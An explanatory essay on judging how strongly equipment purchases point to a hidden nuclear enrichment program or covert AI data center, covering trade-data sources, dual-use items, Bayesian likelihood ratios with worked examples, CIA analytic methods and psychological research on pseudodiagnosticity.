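# How strongly an equipment purchase points to a hidden weapons or AI computing program

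## What equipment purchases can reveal

A government that builds nuclear weapons in secret can rarely make everything it needs at home. It buys machine tools, metals and instruments abroad, from companies that keep invoices, apply for export licences and fill in customs forms. Other governments, international inspectors and private researchers study these purchases for signs of a hidden program, meaning a weapons or computing effort that its owner conceals from inspectors, rivals or treaty partners. Computing is a recent addition to that definition. If states ever agree to limit the training of advanced AI models, purchases might reveal a secret data center in much the same way.

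In November 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, set up a unit to analyse such purchases. Tarvainen (2009), then head of the unit, explained in *Unfair Trade* that the developers of an undeclared program have to buy sensitive items on the open market, and that analysing the traces they leave may give early warning.

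An observer can see an equipment purchase but not its purpose. For example, European law controls the export of electronic pressure gauges of a certain accuracy because an enrichment plant can use them to measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that carries uranium through the plant. But Versino, Cojazzi and Contini note in *Understanding nuclear trade* that chemical works and semiconductor factories use the same gauges. A customs officer learns who declared a gauge and at what price, but not where it will be installed. Most things that a weapons program buys have at least one innocent explanation, meaning a use that does not involve the hidden program.

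A dual-use item is equipment or material with both ordinary and weapons uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, lists items that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or to uninspected nuclear work but also have non-nuclear uses, for example in industry. DAE Myanmar's *List of Nuclear-Related Dual-use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2018) follows the same categories and includes both ordinary machine tools and flow-forming machines, which press metal into thin-walled tubes. The European Union's definition is wider and covers anything with both civil and military uses, including software, according to the EUR-Lex summary. The EU's list also extends well beyond nuclear goods, and the November 2025 revision covers advanced computing circuits, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to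 Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

Whether an item is on an export-control list is a poor measure of how much an analyst can learn from its purchase. Under the EU's "catch-all" rule, which BMWET's *Dual Use* describes for Austrian exporters, selling an unlisted item can also require a licence. In *Integrating IAEA's Physical Model with JRC's The Big Table document search tool*, Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues (2013) write that the Nuclear Suppliers Group removed some items from its lists because they had become too common to control, and that some of these can still be signs of nuclear work.

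### How a purchase comes to light

Customs records are the broadest source. A single record may give a product code, a written description, the quantity, the value, the date, the ports and the names of the parties. Private companies sell such records for many countries. The product codes are the weak point because the international system sorts all traded goods into only about 5,000 groups, and the group for pressure gauges includes both controlled and ordinary instruments. Versino and colleagues used price to narrow the search. A controlled gauge sells for around $1,000, more than the common kind and less than the most sophisticated ones. They therefore kept only monthly exports to one unnamed country that averaged $800 to $1,200 per gauge, which left a short list of trades worth asking about.

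Filtering trade data by price works as long as the declared price is true. Russell and Boureston (2012), in *Illicit Trafficking Challenges*, describe a Pakistani buyer, Nadeem Akhtar, whose group acquired valves, switching gear and calibration equipment in the United States between 2005 and 2010. The group undervalued the goods, described them falsely and hid the real end user behind third parties. A filter that looks for high-priced gauges would miss an undervalued one. Some countries also publish no trade data, and Tarvainen warns that a state may not know what passes through its own free-trade zones.

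Public tenders are at the other extreme, because the buyer announces the purchase. DESNZ's *Nuclear Safeguards Programme*, a British notice, lists the energy department as the buyer and technical support to nuclear inspectors as the purpose. Someone building a secret plant would not advertise it this way. Tenders are still useful because they show what a country's hospitals, universities and power companies normally buy, which an analyst needs to know to judge whether an order is unusual.

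Suppliers know about attempted purchases that customs records omit because a company turned down a strange request or a government refused the export licence. The IAEA asked for this information in 2006, and by the end of 2007 it had approached some 20 states, several of which began to report refused exports and unfilled inquiries. An earlier plan for the agency's board to ask every member state to volunteer such data produced no recommendation. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another about refusals so that one country does not license what another has blocked, but Tarvainen wrote in 2009 that the IAEA did not regularly receive those notices. An analyst may therefore hear of no suspicious inquiries because they lack access to the reports, even if such inquiries were made.

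The most detailed cases come from seizures, prosecutions and purchase inquiries intercepted by intelligence services. The US Justice Department counted more than 250 cases over five years in which people from China, Iran, Pakistan, Syria and elsewhere conspired to obtain high technology with possible military uses. Russell and Boureston point out that these are only the known cases. Court files over-represent clumsy buyers because they record the smugglers who were caught.

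Trade data works best as a first screen. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares the search for undeclared nuclear sites to pooled medical testing, and recommends using cheap methods with many false alarms to pick out suspects, then costlier, more reliable methods to settle each case. Trade screening is one of the cheap methods. C4ADS (2021), a research group that works on illicit networks, found public data effective at identifying high-risk nuclear trade, provided that the analysis can handle the volume and messiness of real records.

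### From inquiry to installed machine

A report of "a purchase" may refer to different events. The earliest is usually an inquiry, in which a buyer asks a supplier about price and availability, often attaching a specification of the exact dimensions, material, tolerances and finish wanted. An inquiry costs almost nothing, so a trader may send one for a client who never places the order, and a serious buyer may send one to each of ten suppliers, producing ten alarming reports of a single need. But the specification may be the most exact description of that need that an outsider ever sees.

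An order commits the buyer's money and fixes a quantity. A shipment adds a date, a route and a recipient, though the recipient may be a front. The network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who supplied his own country's nuclear program and then sold to Iran, Libya and North Korea, moved goods through Turkey and Dubai, so a record that lists an importer in Dubai could show only an intermediate stop. When customs officers seize a shipment, they can measure and test the goods, which removes most doubt about what they are, but the seizure also keeps them from the buyer. It can therefore make an analyst more confident that somebody wants an enrichment plant while lowering the estimate of how close they are to running one.

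Equipment shows its use directly only once it is installed, and outsiders seldom get to see it then. In *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions*, Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues divide the life of a secret enrichment plant into construction, procurement with installation, and operation. During early construction, satellite images show nothing specific to enrichment. Once the plant is operating, its power supply, heat, noise or waste may reveal it, or it may show almost no outward sign. Procurement produces many specific indicators, some of which analysts may find long before the equipment is installed. This early warning is the main reason to use sales records, even though they are ambiguous.

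A state may also import the machines that make a part, instead of the finished part, and set up its own workshop. Pakistan bought both raw materials and the machines to work them. When a state makes the part itself, there is no order for the part to detect, and investigators have to look for purchases of production equipment, which tends to have more civilian customers.

### The parts of a gas centrifuge plant

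A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. *Gas centrifuge*, a short description by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), outlines the process. Uranium gas enters a cylinder that spins at high speed. The heavier molecules move to the wall, the lighter ones gather near the center, and the slightly enriched stream passes to the next cylinder.

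Two features of a centrifuge explain most of the famous procurement cases. Its spinning cylinder, or rotor, is a thin tube, so inspectors care about metal tubes and the flow-forming machines that can make them. The rotor also needs support as it spins, and *How a Centrifuge Works*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists bearings with low friction and low wear among the essentials. A magnet can hold up a spinning part without touching it, so inspectors are also interested in ring-shaped magnets.

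A single centrifuge handles only a little gas and can't enrich uranium enough, so operators run machines side by side, sometimes hundreds of them, and feed the output of each group into another. This arrangement is called a cascade. The quantity someone buys therefore matters as well as the type. A university laboratory might want three precise tubes, while a plant wants thousands of identical ones, along with pumps, valves, gauges and power supplies. These other things that a program would have to buy or make are its companion goods. A large order alone proves little, since any mass producer orders identical parts by the thousand.

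### The parts of an AI data center

An AI data center is a building full of AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. The chips sit in servers, and a fast network connects the servers so that many chips can work on one problem. Transformers and switchgear deliver electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, so the building also needs cooling equipment.

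Operators use these chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by running enormous amounts of data through the chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers step by step. A frontier training run produces a model among the most capable of its time. In a large run, thousands of chips train one model together and repeatedly exchange partial results, so a slow network delays the whole group. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Separate copies of the model can handle separate requests, so distant parts of the building exchange much less data. Training and inference can overlap, since some current training methods have the model generate large numbers of answers and learn from them.

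In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that rules might apply at the scale of thousands of AI chips used for several months. They distinguish hidden data centers from undeclared work inside known ones. Purchase records mainly help detect hidden data centers, because an operator who breaks a rule inside a declared site may not need to buy anything.

If customs records show a sudden surge in chip imports, far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, that would justify an inspection. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that such a surge would indicate a violation. That seems too strong, because a reseller's stockpile, or a commercial site that its owner has not yet announced, would produce the same surge. They also list ways a state could avoid customs records altogether, such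 as using older chips or making its own.

Nuclear researchers have met this difficulty before. Janssens and colleagues call it a major challenge to detect extra production in a country that already makes the relevant equipment for declared plants, because the hidden production looks just like the declared production. A handful of states are in this position for enrichment, but every country with a large commercial data-center industry is in the same position for AI computing.

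### Capability, intent and concealment

A suspicious order raises three questions: what the item can do, what the buyer plans to do with it, and whether the buyer is hiding it. Commentary often conflates them, but the answers can differ. An engineer can judge from the specification whether a tube would survive as a rotor, no matter who bought it. Judging the buyer's plans takes other evidence, such as the budget or what else the buyer ordered. Signs of concealment in the sale include false labels, front companies, and a made-up end user.

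*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) distinguishes three strategies that states use to pursue nuclear weapons, which are hedging, hiding and sprinting. A state that hedges builds advanced capability openly under a lawful civilian program and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A state that hides relies on secrecy, covert buying and deception, hoping to present a finished arsenal. A state that sprints wants the weapon quickly and is no longer much concerned about being noticed. A hedging state may therefore buy very sensitive equipment legally and with the proper paperwork, and an analyst who looks only for smuggling will miss it.

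Buyers without a weapons program often hide purchases too. A firm under sanctions may use a front company to get spare parts for an oil refinery, and a chip buyer may hide an order from competitors. It matters whom the buyer is deceiving. Akhtar's group lied to American export officials, which is good evidence that it expected them to refuse but much weaker evidence of what the valves were for.

Some concealment also looks like ordinary trade. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, by Renda, Kim and colleagues, lists ways to disguise imports: buying from several suppliers, using intermediaries, mixing the goods with legitimate uses, and claiming a legitimate use. Honest manufacturers do all of these things too, though not to disguise anything. Pakistan's buyers hid critical components in long lists of useless materials. That is harder to explain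 innocently, but someone has to notice the critical components in the list.

### Items that analysts call specific, and items they call ambiguous

Much of the argument over procurement evidence concerns the difference between items that supposedly have one use and items that have many. The IAEA applies this distinction in its Physical Model, an internal reference on every route to weapons-usable material, which grades the signs of each activity. According to Renda and colleagues, a strong indicator is necessary and sufficient for the activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither.

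These definitions give no grade to a part that fits only one of several centrifuge designs, although it is exactly what an analyst would hope to find. Such a part is nearly sufficient to show that its buyer is building centrifuges, but it is not necessary, because a program could choose another design. In practice the agency seems to use a simpler rule. According to the 2013 report on the Physical Model, the strength of an indicator depends on how specific it is to the process.

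For goods used only in nuclear work, Janssens and colleagues think that even an attempted purchase could justify asking the state for an explanation or a special inspection. They treat dual-use goods as weaker evidence that inspectors should still analyse. Ring magnets and flow-forming machines are considered specific to nuclear work, while transformers and cooling plant are not, since factories and hospitals also buy them. American agencies disagreed about whether the aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to import before the 2003 war were specific to nuclear work.

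The strength of the evidence also depends on what an item is specific to. An AI chip is highly specific to AI computing, but AI computing is a lawful business, so buying the chip is only weak evidence that someone is hiding a program. The same is partly true of a centrifuge part in a country that enriches uranium under inspection.

Evidence labeled weak can still have value. Before Libya's secret weapons program became public in December 2003, the IAEA had picked up weak indications there, but according to Tarvainen it was not sure whether they were important.

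## Turning a purchase into a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule shows how far weak indications, such as those from Libya, should move an estimate. An analyst starts with how likely a hidden program seemed before the purchase came to light, then compares the chance of seeing such a purchase if the program exists with the chance of seeing it if the program does not.

Write H for "the hidden program exists", E for the evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. The chance that H is true and E also turns up can be calculated in two ways, which must agree:

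P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

The same holds for the opposite hypothesis, not-H:

P(E) × P(not-H | E) = P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(E), which is hard to estimate, and leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = ( P(H) / P(not-H) ) × ( P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) )

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the program exists after the analyst has taken the evidence into account. The first term on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the analyst considered the evidence. The last term is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the program exists divided by its probability if it does not. Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from 1, in either direction.

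For example, an analyst might give a country a 5% chance of having a hidden program, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A customs record then shows an order that the analyst judges ten times as likely if the country has a program as if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by ten gives posterior odds of 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34%.

Counting hypothetical countries gives the same answer. Of 2,000 countries like this one, 100 have a program. If half of those 100 place such an order and 5% of the other 1,900 do, 50 buyers have a program and 95 do not, so about 34% of buyers have one. The order makes a program almost seven times as probable, but still less likely than not, because there are so many countries without a program that even a small share of them outnumbers the buyers with one.

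### What "consistent with a weapons program" leaves out

An official who calls a purchase "consistent with a weapons program" implies that P(E | H) is not tiny but gives no information about P(E | not-H). Purchases of diesel generators and office chairs are also consistent with a weapons program. When the two probabilities are equal, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* (Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi, 2009) describes such evidence as "equally consistent" with both hypotheses.

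ViCBiostat's *Two Biostatistics Seminars*, a set of statistics lectures, illustrates this with a man's skeleton that archaeologists dug up in 2012 at the presumed site of the friary linked to the burial of King Richard III of England. Radiocarbon dating gave a range of 1456 to 1530, which overlaps the king's life. The man was 30 to 34 years old, had severe curvature of the spine, and had suffered numerous battle injuries around the time of death. All of this is consistent with Richard III, but the curvature and injuries together are much stronger evidence than the date, because many people buried at a friary of the period would fit the date range and very few of them would have had both the curvature and the injuries.

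It is equally wrong to look only at how rarely a country without a program would make the purchase. *Lies Damned Lies and Expert Witnesses* (1996), an article on statistics in court, describes the "prosecutor's fallacy", in which people take a small probability of the evidence under innocence as proof of guilt. The related "fallacy of the transposed conditional" confuses P(E | H) with P(H | E). Suppose that only 1% of countries without a program would order a certain valve. The chance that a country which orders one is innocent need not be 1%, because it also depends on the prior and on how many programs would order the valve. If half of all programs would order it, the ratio is 50, and a prior of 5% rises to about 72%. If only 2% would, because most designs don't use that valve, the ratio is 2, and the same prior rises only to about 10%.

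A purchase can also be strong evidence of a hidden program when few such programs would make it. Crupi and colleagues note that evidence can strongly support a hypothesis under which it is improbable, as long as it is even less probable under the alternative. For example, a part that fits only one of several centrifuge designs can be strong evidence, even though programs using the other designs would not buy it.

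*Lies Damned Lies and Expert Witnesses* gives a short proof that the value of evidence should depend on the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses, rather than, say, their difference. Suppose the value is a function f(x, y) of those two probabilities, x and y. If we add an irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss, that has probability d whichever hypothesis is true, the combined evidence has probabilities dx and dy. An irrelevant fact should not change the value, so f(dx, dy) must equal f(x, y) for every d between 0 and 1. This means f can depend only on x/y. The difference x − y would halve when the coin toss was added, even though the toss has no bearing on either hypothesis.

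### Writing the hypotheses

This form of the rule needs two hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. "The tubes are for centrifuges" and "the tubes are for rockets" don't meet that requirement, because the buyer might want the tubes for a third use, which would make both false, or want some for each, which could make both true. A country may also have both a hidden enrichment plant and a rocket factory, so proof that it builds rockets is not proof that it has no plant. The hypotheses to compare are "the country has a hidden enrichment program" and "it does not", and each should allow for ordinary uses of the tubes.

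The table gives illustrative chances that a country orders a certain kind of tube over some period. A program places an order with probability 0.5 and a rocket industry with probability 0.3, independently of each other.

| The country has | Chance that it orders the tubes |
|---|---|
| A hidden program and a rocket industry | 0.65 |
| A hidden program only | 0.5 |
| A rocket industry only | 0.3 |
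| Neither | 0.001 |

If the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the country makes rockets, whether or not it has a program, the order has a probability of about 0.515 with a program and 0.031 without one. The likelihood ratio is about 17. If the analyst then learns that the country does make rockets, the ratio falls to 0.65/0.3, or about 2. If the analyst instead learns that it doesn't, the ratio rises to 500. Researching the buyer's ordinary industry can therefore change how strongly an order points to a program far more than examining the tubes again.

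Suppose inspectors then confirm that the country put the whole order into rockets. A rocket order had a probability of 0.3 with a hidden program and 0.3 without one, so its ratio is 1 and the estimate returns to the original 5% rather than dropping to zero. An official who saw the choice as "weapons or rockets" would have wrongly concluded that the program did not exist. The return to 5% assumes that the program did not use the rocket factory as a cover and divert some tubes from the same order.

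The CIA had the same difficulty when it tested Bayes' rule on political warning around 1970. Jack Zlotnick, an analyst who took part, wrote in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (published in the agency's journal in 1972) that a "no change" hypothesis usually contains several others. In his example, a large power threatens a small neighbor and moves troops to the border. The analyst splits "no invasion" into "heavy pressure without invasion" and "no extreme pressure". By the time the troops move, earlier threats have almost ruled out "no extreme pressure". Heavy pressure would also explain the troops, so the likelihood ratio between invasion and no invasion is close to 1 when the evidence looks most alarming. Similarly, what an analyst already knows about a country's industry affects how much they can learn from a new purchase. Later sections cover how one purchase affects the meaning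 of the next.

The hypotheses also need dates. Zlotnick observed that evidence about a government's current policy loses value with time, because a hypothesis about policy in January is not quite the same as one about policy in February. A centrifuge part bought in 1995 is good evidence of a program in 1995 but weaker evidence of one today, since the state may have dropped the work. An analyst who applies the 1995 ratio unchanged will overrate the present danger.

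### When the purchase is only a report

So far we have assumed that the purchase happened. More often, an analyst has only a report of it, which can be false because an informant might invent a story or a translator might confuse two grades of steel. The likelihood ratio therefore has to compare how probable the report is with and without a hidden program.

Take a purchase that has a probability of 0.5 with a hidden program and 0.0005 without one (all the numbers here are illustrative). Its likelihood ratio is 1,000. Suppose the analyst would receive a report with probability 0.8 if the purchase took place, and a false report with probability 0.01 if it did not. With a program, a report can come from a real purchase or from a mistake:

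0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.405

Without a program, the same sum is:

0.0005 × 0.8 + 0.9995 × 0.01 = 0.0104

The report has a likelihood ratio of about 39, so it raises a prior of 5% to about 67%. A confirmed purchase would raise the same prior to about 98%.

Almost all of the loss comes from false reports. In a country without a program, about 96% of the reports would be false, because real purchases of this kind are so rare there. Even if no country without a program ever bought the item, the report's ratio would rise only from 39 to 40.5. If every program was also certain to buy it, the ratio would be 0.8/0.01 = 80, the highest these two reporting rates allow for any report, however incriminating the purchase.

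Better checking can raise the cap. A second, independent source with the same error rates would increase the ratio in this example from 39 to about 760, because two such sources are very unlikely to both report the same nonexistent purchase. If two newspapers rely on the same official, the ratio stays at 39. A seized shipment, which engineers can measure, is much stronger evidence than an intercepted inquiry.

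The false-report rate is hard to judge fairly because, as Zlotnick warned, an analyst's opinion of a report's accuracy depends on what the analyst already believes about the hypotheses. In 1962, Cuban refugees claimed to have seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would also have found the refugees hard to believe. Doubting them for that reason counts the prior twice, once in the odds and again in the reliability of the source. The same mistake can raise the estimate when a country's bad reputation makes people accept flimsy reports about it. The simple calculation also assumes that false reports are equally common with and without a program. A hostile exile group may send false reports about a country whether or not it has a program, so the analyst should use a rate that fits the source and the country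 rather than a general average.

### Weight of evidence

Likelihood ratios multiply, which makes long chains of evidence awkward to handle by eye. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on German ciphers with Alan Turing during the Second World War, used the logarithm of the ratio instead, which turns multiplication into addition, and called it the weight of evidence. In Turing's unit, the deciban, the weight is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, a ratio of 2 is about 3, and a ratio of 1 is 0. Evidence against the program has a negative weight.

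In the illustrative case at the start of the section, the prior of 5% is about −12.8 decibans. The order adds 10, giving −2.8 decibans, or a probability of about 34%. The report with a ratio of 39 would have added 15.9 decibans, and the confirmed purchase would have added 30.

Forensic laboratories face a similar problem when they explain a match to a court, and some translate likelihood ratios into words. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published this scale in 2015. The decibans are added here for comparison.

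| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Support for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 3 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | 10 to 20 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | 20 to 30 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 30 to 40 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 40 to 60 | Very strong |
| Over 1,000,000 | Over 60 | Extremely strong |

On this scale, the report with a ratio of 39 gives "moderate" support and the confirmed purchase is at the border of "strong". These words describe the strength of the evidence, but readers can easily mistake them for the probability of the hypothesis. A very improbable hypothesis can still be improbable after strong support. For example, a ratio of 1,000 raises a prior of one in 10,000 to only about 9%.

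### How the CIA tried to use the idea

In the CIA trials, analysts estimated only the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence, and a computer multiplied the running odds by it. Zlotnick wrote the rule as R = PL, where R is the revised odds, P the prior odds and L the likelihood ratio. He called L the measure of an item's "diagnosticity". If a troop deployment seemed twice as likely before a war as in peacetime, the analyst entered 2/1.

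He gave two reasons for dividing the work this way. Some psychologists had found that people judge single pieces of evidence better than they combine many, so the machine did the combining. An analyst who has to imagine each hypothesis as true in turn also has less reason to defend an opinion he has already stated. A purchase analyst could work the same way by writing down the ratio for an order before looking at how it changes the estimate.

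Zlotnick found that this routine handles evidence badly when the evidence might influence the policy being assessed. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. He meant to prevent a shipment, so the warning was a possible cause of Soviet policy, whereas a Soviet troop movement would be a result of it. An analyst applying the routine mechanically would still raise the odds that missiles were on their way, because Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if they were. In procurement, an order is a result of a program, but a smuggler's unsolicited offer of centrifuge parts might persuade a government to start one. For causal evidence, Zlotnick recommended that the analyst imagine even odds, judge directly what the odds would be after the news, and use that figure as the ratio.

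The trials did not show that the method beat ordinary analysis. Researchers could test it on old crises, where they had to keep out hindsight, or on current events, which seldom end in a surprise. Zlotnick concluded that a few interesting cases could not settle the matter and that the results justified more testing. A later CIA account, *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, says that the Middle East was the most complex of its three studies and that the analyses of it were "less satisfying" than the others. Hidden weapons programs are rarer than border crises, so checking analysts' ratios for them against outcomes would take even longer.

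Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, used the idea of diagnosticity without the arithmetic. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out a method of the same name. A group of people with different perspectives lists the possible hypotheses, since research shows that individuals are poor at thinking of them all. The analyst then lists the evidence and arguments for and against each one and builds a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst reads across each row to see whether that item is diagnostic. An item that fits every hypothesis equally well does not help to choose between them.

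The matrix deals with the "consistent with" problem because the analyst must also fill in the innocent column, but it is weaker at showing how strong the evidence is. According to Dhami et al. (2019), the method asks analysts to rate each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. An order with a probability of 0.5 with a program and 0.0005 without one is possible in both cases, so a strict analyst might mark it "consistent" in both columns, which would make a ratio of 1,000 look like a ratio of 1. An analyst can fix this by writing rough probabilities in the cells, which turns Heuer's matrix back into Zlotnick's method.

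The US National Academies call the method perhaps the best known of the structured techniques for intelligence analysts, but there is little evidence that it improves judgment. Dhami et al. randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem for which the researchers knew the correct probabilities. The analysts who used it did not follow all its steps. The results on confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, were mixed, and the method may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. This was one small exercise, but it gives no reason to think that filling in a matrix is enough by itself.

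### Why analysts forget the innocent column

Psychologists have studied whether people look for both halves of a likelihood ratio when they can choose which evidence to see. Michael Doherty and three colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 1979, which Bond, Ormerod and Ball describe in *Pseudodiagnosticity misdiagnosed?* (2013). Participants imagined finding an old pot on the seabed, with curved handles and smooth clay, and had to decide which of two islands it came from. They could uncover two of four hidden figures, which gave the share of each island's pots that had curved handles and the share that had smooth clay.

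In the 1979 study, a likelihood ratio required figures for the same feature from both of the islands being compared. *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues, 1981) reports that the overwhelming majority of participants in that study chose two figures that could not form a likelihood ratio and then drew conclusions from them. This habit was named pseudodiagnosticity in the 1979 study.

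The 1981 paper reports a repeat of the task with new pots and 167 students who gave complete answers. The pot in the first round had a wide mouth and curved handles. On Coral Island, 61% of pots had wide mouths and 52% had curved handles. A student who uncovered only those two figures would see that most Coral pots had each feature and would choose Coral. But on Shell Island the figures were 66% and 58%, so both features slightly favored Shell. If the features are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises the probability of Shell from 50% to about 55%.

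In that first round, 20% of the 87 students in the control group uncovered a matching pair. By the fourth round, after being told each time which island was more likely, 33% did. The other 80 students also had to uncover a third figure in each round, which always completed a pair, and the share who found a pair before that rose from 26% to 71%. The students who improved most had just given a wrong answer and then seen the pair that explained why it was wrong. Students who had used the wrong data but happened to be right usually kept using it. An analyst who once made a correct accusation from weak evidence may likewise keep relying on such evidence.

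Advanced medical students showed the same habit despite their training. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1982 study of 65 of them. The students learned that 84% of patients with disease A have a rash, and could ask for one more figure to decide between A and disease B. Only 11 asked for the rate of the rash in disease B on both of the problems they received. Purchase analysts make the same choice when they learn that a centrifuge plant needs a certain tube and then ask whether it also needs the magnets, pumps and valves. Even if every answer is yes, the analysts still haven't learned how many ordinary factories buy the same things.

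People do better when they can see both probabilities. The 1996 paper describes an experiment in which participants had to decide whether an imaginary creature was a Glom or a Fizo. A list showed how common each feature was in both groups. For example, 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops. Most participants asked about the features that separated the groups best. A form could apply this finding with almost no extra work by leaving a blank next to every purchase for the probability that an innocent buyer would make it.

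Crupi and colleagues dispute that the original choices were mistakes. Participants had only to pick the more probable hypothesis, and both features of the pot counted toward that. Crupi's team calculates that the usual choices were largely the best ones for picking correctly. Bond and colleagues make a similar argument. They fill in each missing figure with a neutral guess of 50%, so a high figure for one island favors that island. *Illusory Diagnosticity and Preference Hierarchy Under Numerically Opaque Stimulus Conditions* (Anderson and Doherty, 2023) responds with three further studies, designed to avoid these disputes, in which people again tended to seek non-diagnostic information.

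The dispute matters less for procurement than it might seem. A neutral guess of 50% may be reasonable for pots, but the chance that a country without a program buys a given part could be 0.3 or 0.0005. The likelihood ratio depends heavily on that chance, so an analyst who hasn't estimated it can't assume a middling value.

### Where the numbers come from

Many analysts object that nobody knows these probabilities, so the method presents guesses as calculation. Zlotnick met this complaint too. Critics said that analysts would disagree about the exact figures and that people who think in words find it hard to state a degree of belief as a number. Supporters replied that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much but less visibly, and that people already state degrees of belief as numbers whenever they agree on betting odds. The supporters are right that numbers make disagreement visible,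 but that does not mean anyone's numbers are accurate.

Unlike political intentions, purchases can usually be counted. Customs records and public tenders show which countries bought an item, and most of those countries probably have no hidden program. If 3 of 150 such countries bought tubes of a certain specification in the past ten years, the innocent rate is about 2% per decade. This figure is also illustrative, and an analyst would adjust it for gaps in the records and for the size of each country's industry.

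If none of the 150 countries bought the tubes, the innocent rate could still be as high as about 2%. When an event fails to occur in n independent cases, statisticians can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. If half of all programs would buy the tubes, the records therefore support a ratio of at least 25. A ratio of 1,000 would require an innocent rate of 0.05%, and showing that from records alone would take about 6,000 independent cases without a purchase. Engineering knowledge can sometimes fill the gap, for example if the part would be useless in any other machine. An analyst should say when a ratio rests on that judgment, so that other engineers can challenge it.

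Where counting is impossible, the analyst can give a range for each input and check whether the conclusion still holds. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of Heuer's book, recommends stating assumptions and testing how sensitive the conclusions are to them. The table does this for the report discussed above, changing one input per row and keeping the others at their starting values. Those starting values include a 5% prior and give a 67% chance of a hidden program. All the ranges are illustrative.

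| Input | Starting value | Range | Chance of a hidden program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a program | 5% | 1% to 20% | 28% to 91% |
| Chance of the purchase with a program | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 31% to 78% |
| Chance of the purchase without one | 0.0005 | 0.005 to 0.00005 | 60% to 68% |
| Chance of a report if the purchase is real | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 57% to 71% |
| Chance of a false report | 0.01 | 0.1 to 0.001 | 19% to 94% |

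Three inputs can change whether a program looks more likely than not: the prior, the chance that a program would make this purchase, and the false-report rate. The innocent purchase rate can't change this, although its range covers a factor of 100. At this stage, analysts who disagree about how rare the part is in ordinary industry would do better to check the report than to settle that disagreement.

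Once they have confirmed the purchase, the innocent rate matters a great deal. Across the same range, the likelihood ratio of a confirmed purchase runs from 100 to 10,000. With a 5% prior, the chance of a program rises from 84% to 99.8%, so the chance that the accused country is innocent falls from about one in six to one in 500.

Changing one input at a time can also miss the combined effect of several small changes. In the same example, lowering the prior from 5% to 3% gives a probability of about 55% that the program exists, and raising the false-report rate from 0.01 to 0.015 gives about 58%. Making both changes together gives about 45%, although neither is large. A careful analyst therefore also calculates a case in which several inputs are modestly unfavorable at once, and reports the range of results along with the inputs that produce the lowest and highest values.

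## Judging how specific an item is: ring magnets, spark gaps and flow-forming machines

Analysts who disagree about a purchase are often describing it at different levels of detail. One may describe an order as "ring magnets", which loudspeaker makers buy in bulk, while another describes it as magnets of the size and strength that fit a particular centrifuge. Both descriptions can be true, but they have very different likelihood ratios.

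An analyst can avoid the confusion by narrowing the description in steps. Start with the item's name. Add the specification, and estimate how many ordinary buyers want exactly that. Then add the quantity and the buyer. Each step has its own ratio, and the ratios multiply:

ratio for the order = (ratio for the name) × (ratio for the specification, given the name) × (ratio for the quantity and buyer, given the name and specification)

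This example uses illustrative numbers for ring magnet orders over ten years. Almost every country buys some ring magnets, so the name alone has a ratio of about 1. Suppose 30% of countries with a hidden enrichment program order magnets that fit a known centrifuge, since the others make their own or use a different design, and 3% of countries without a program order the same magnets for some other machine. The ratio is then 10. Suppose also that a third of the matching orders from countries with a program are for thousands of magnets and come from a buyer with no ordinary use for them, compared with one in 150 of the matching orders from other countries. That multiplies the ratio by 50, to 500.

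Each added detail makes a matching order less likely, whether or not there is a hidden program. With a program, the chance of such an order falls from nearly 100% to 30% and then to 10%. Without one, it falls much faster, from nearly 100% to 3% and then to 0.02%, so the ratio of the first chance to the second rises.

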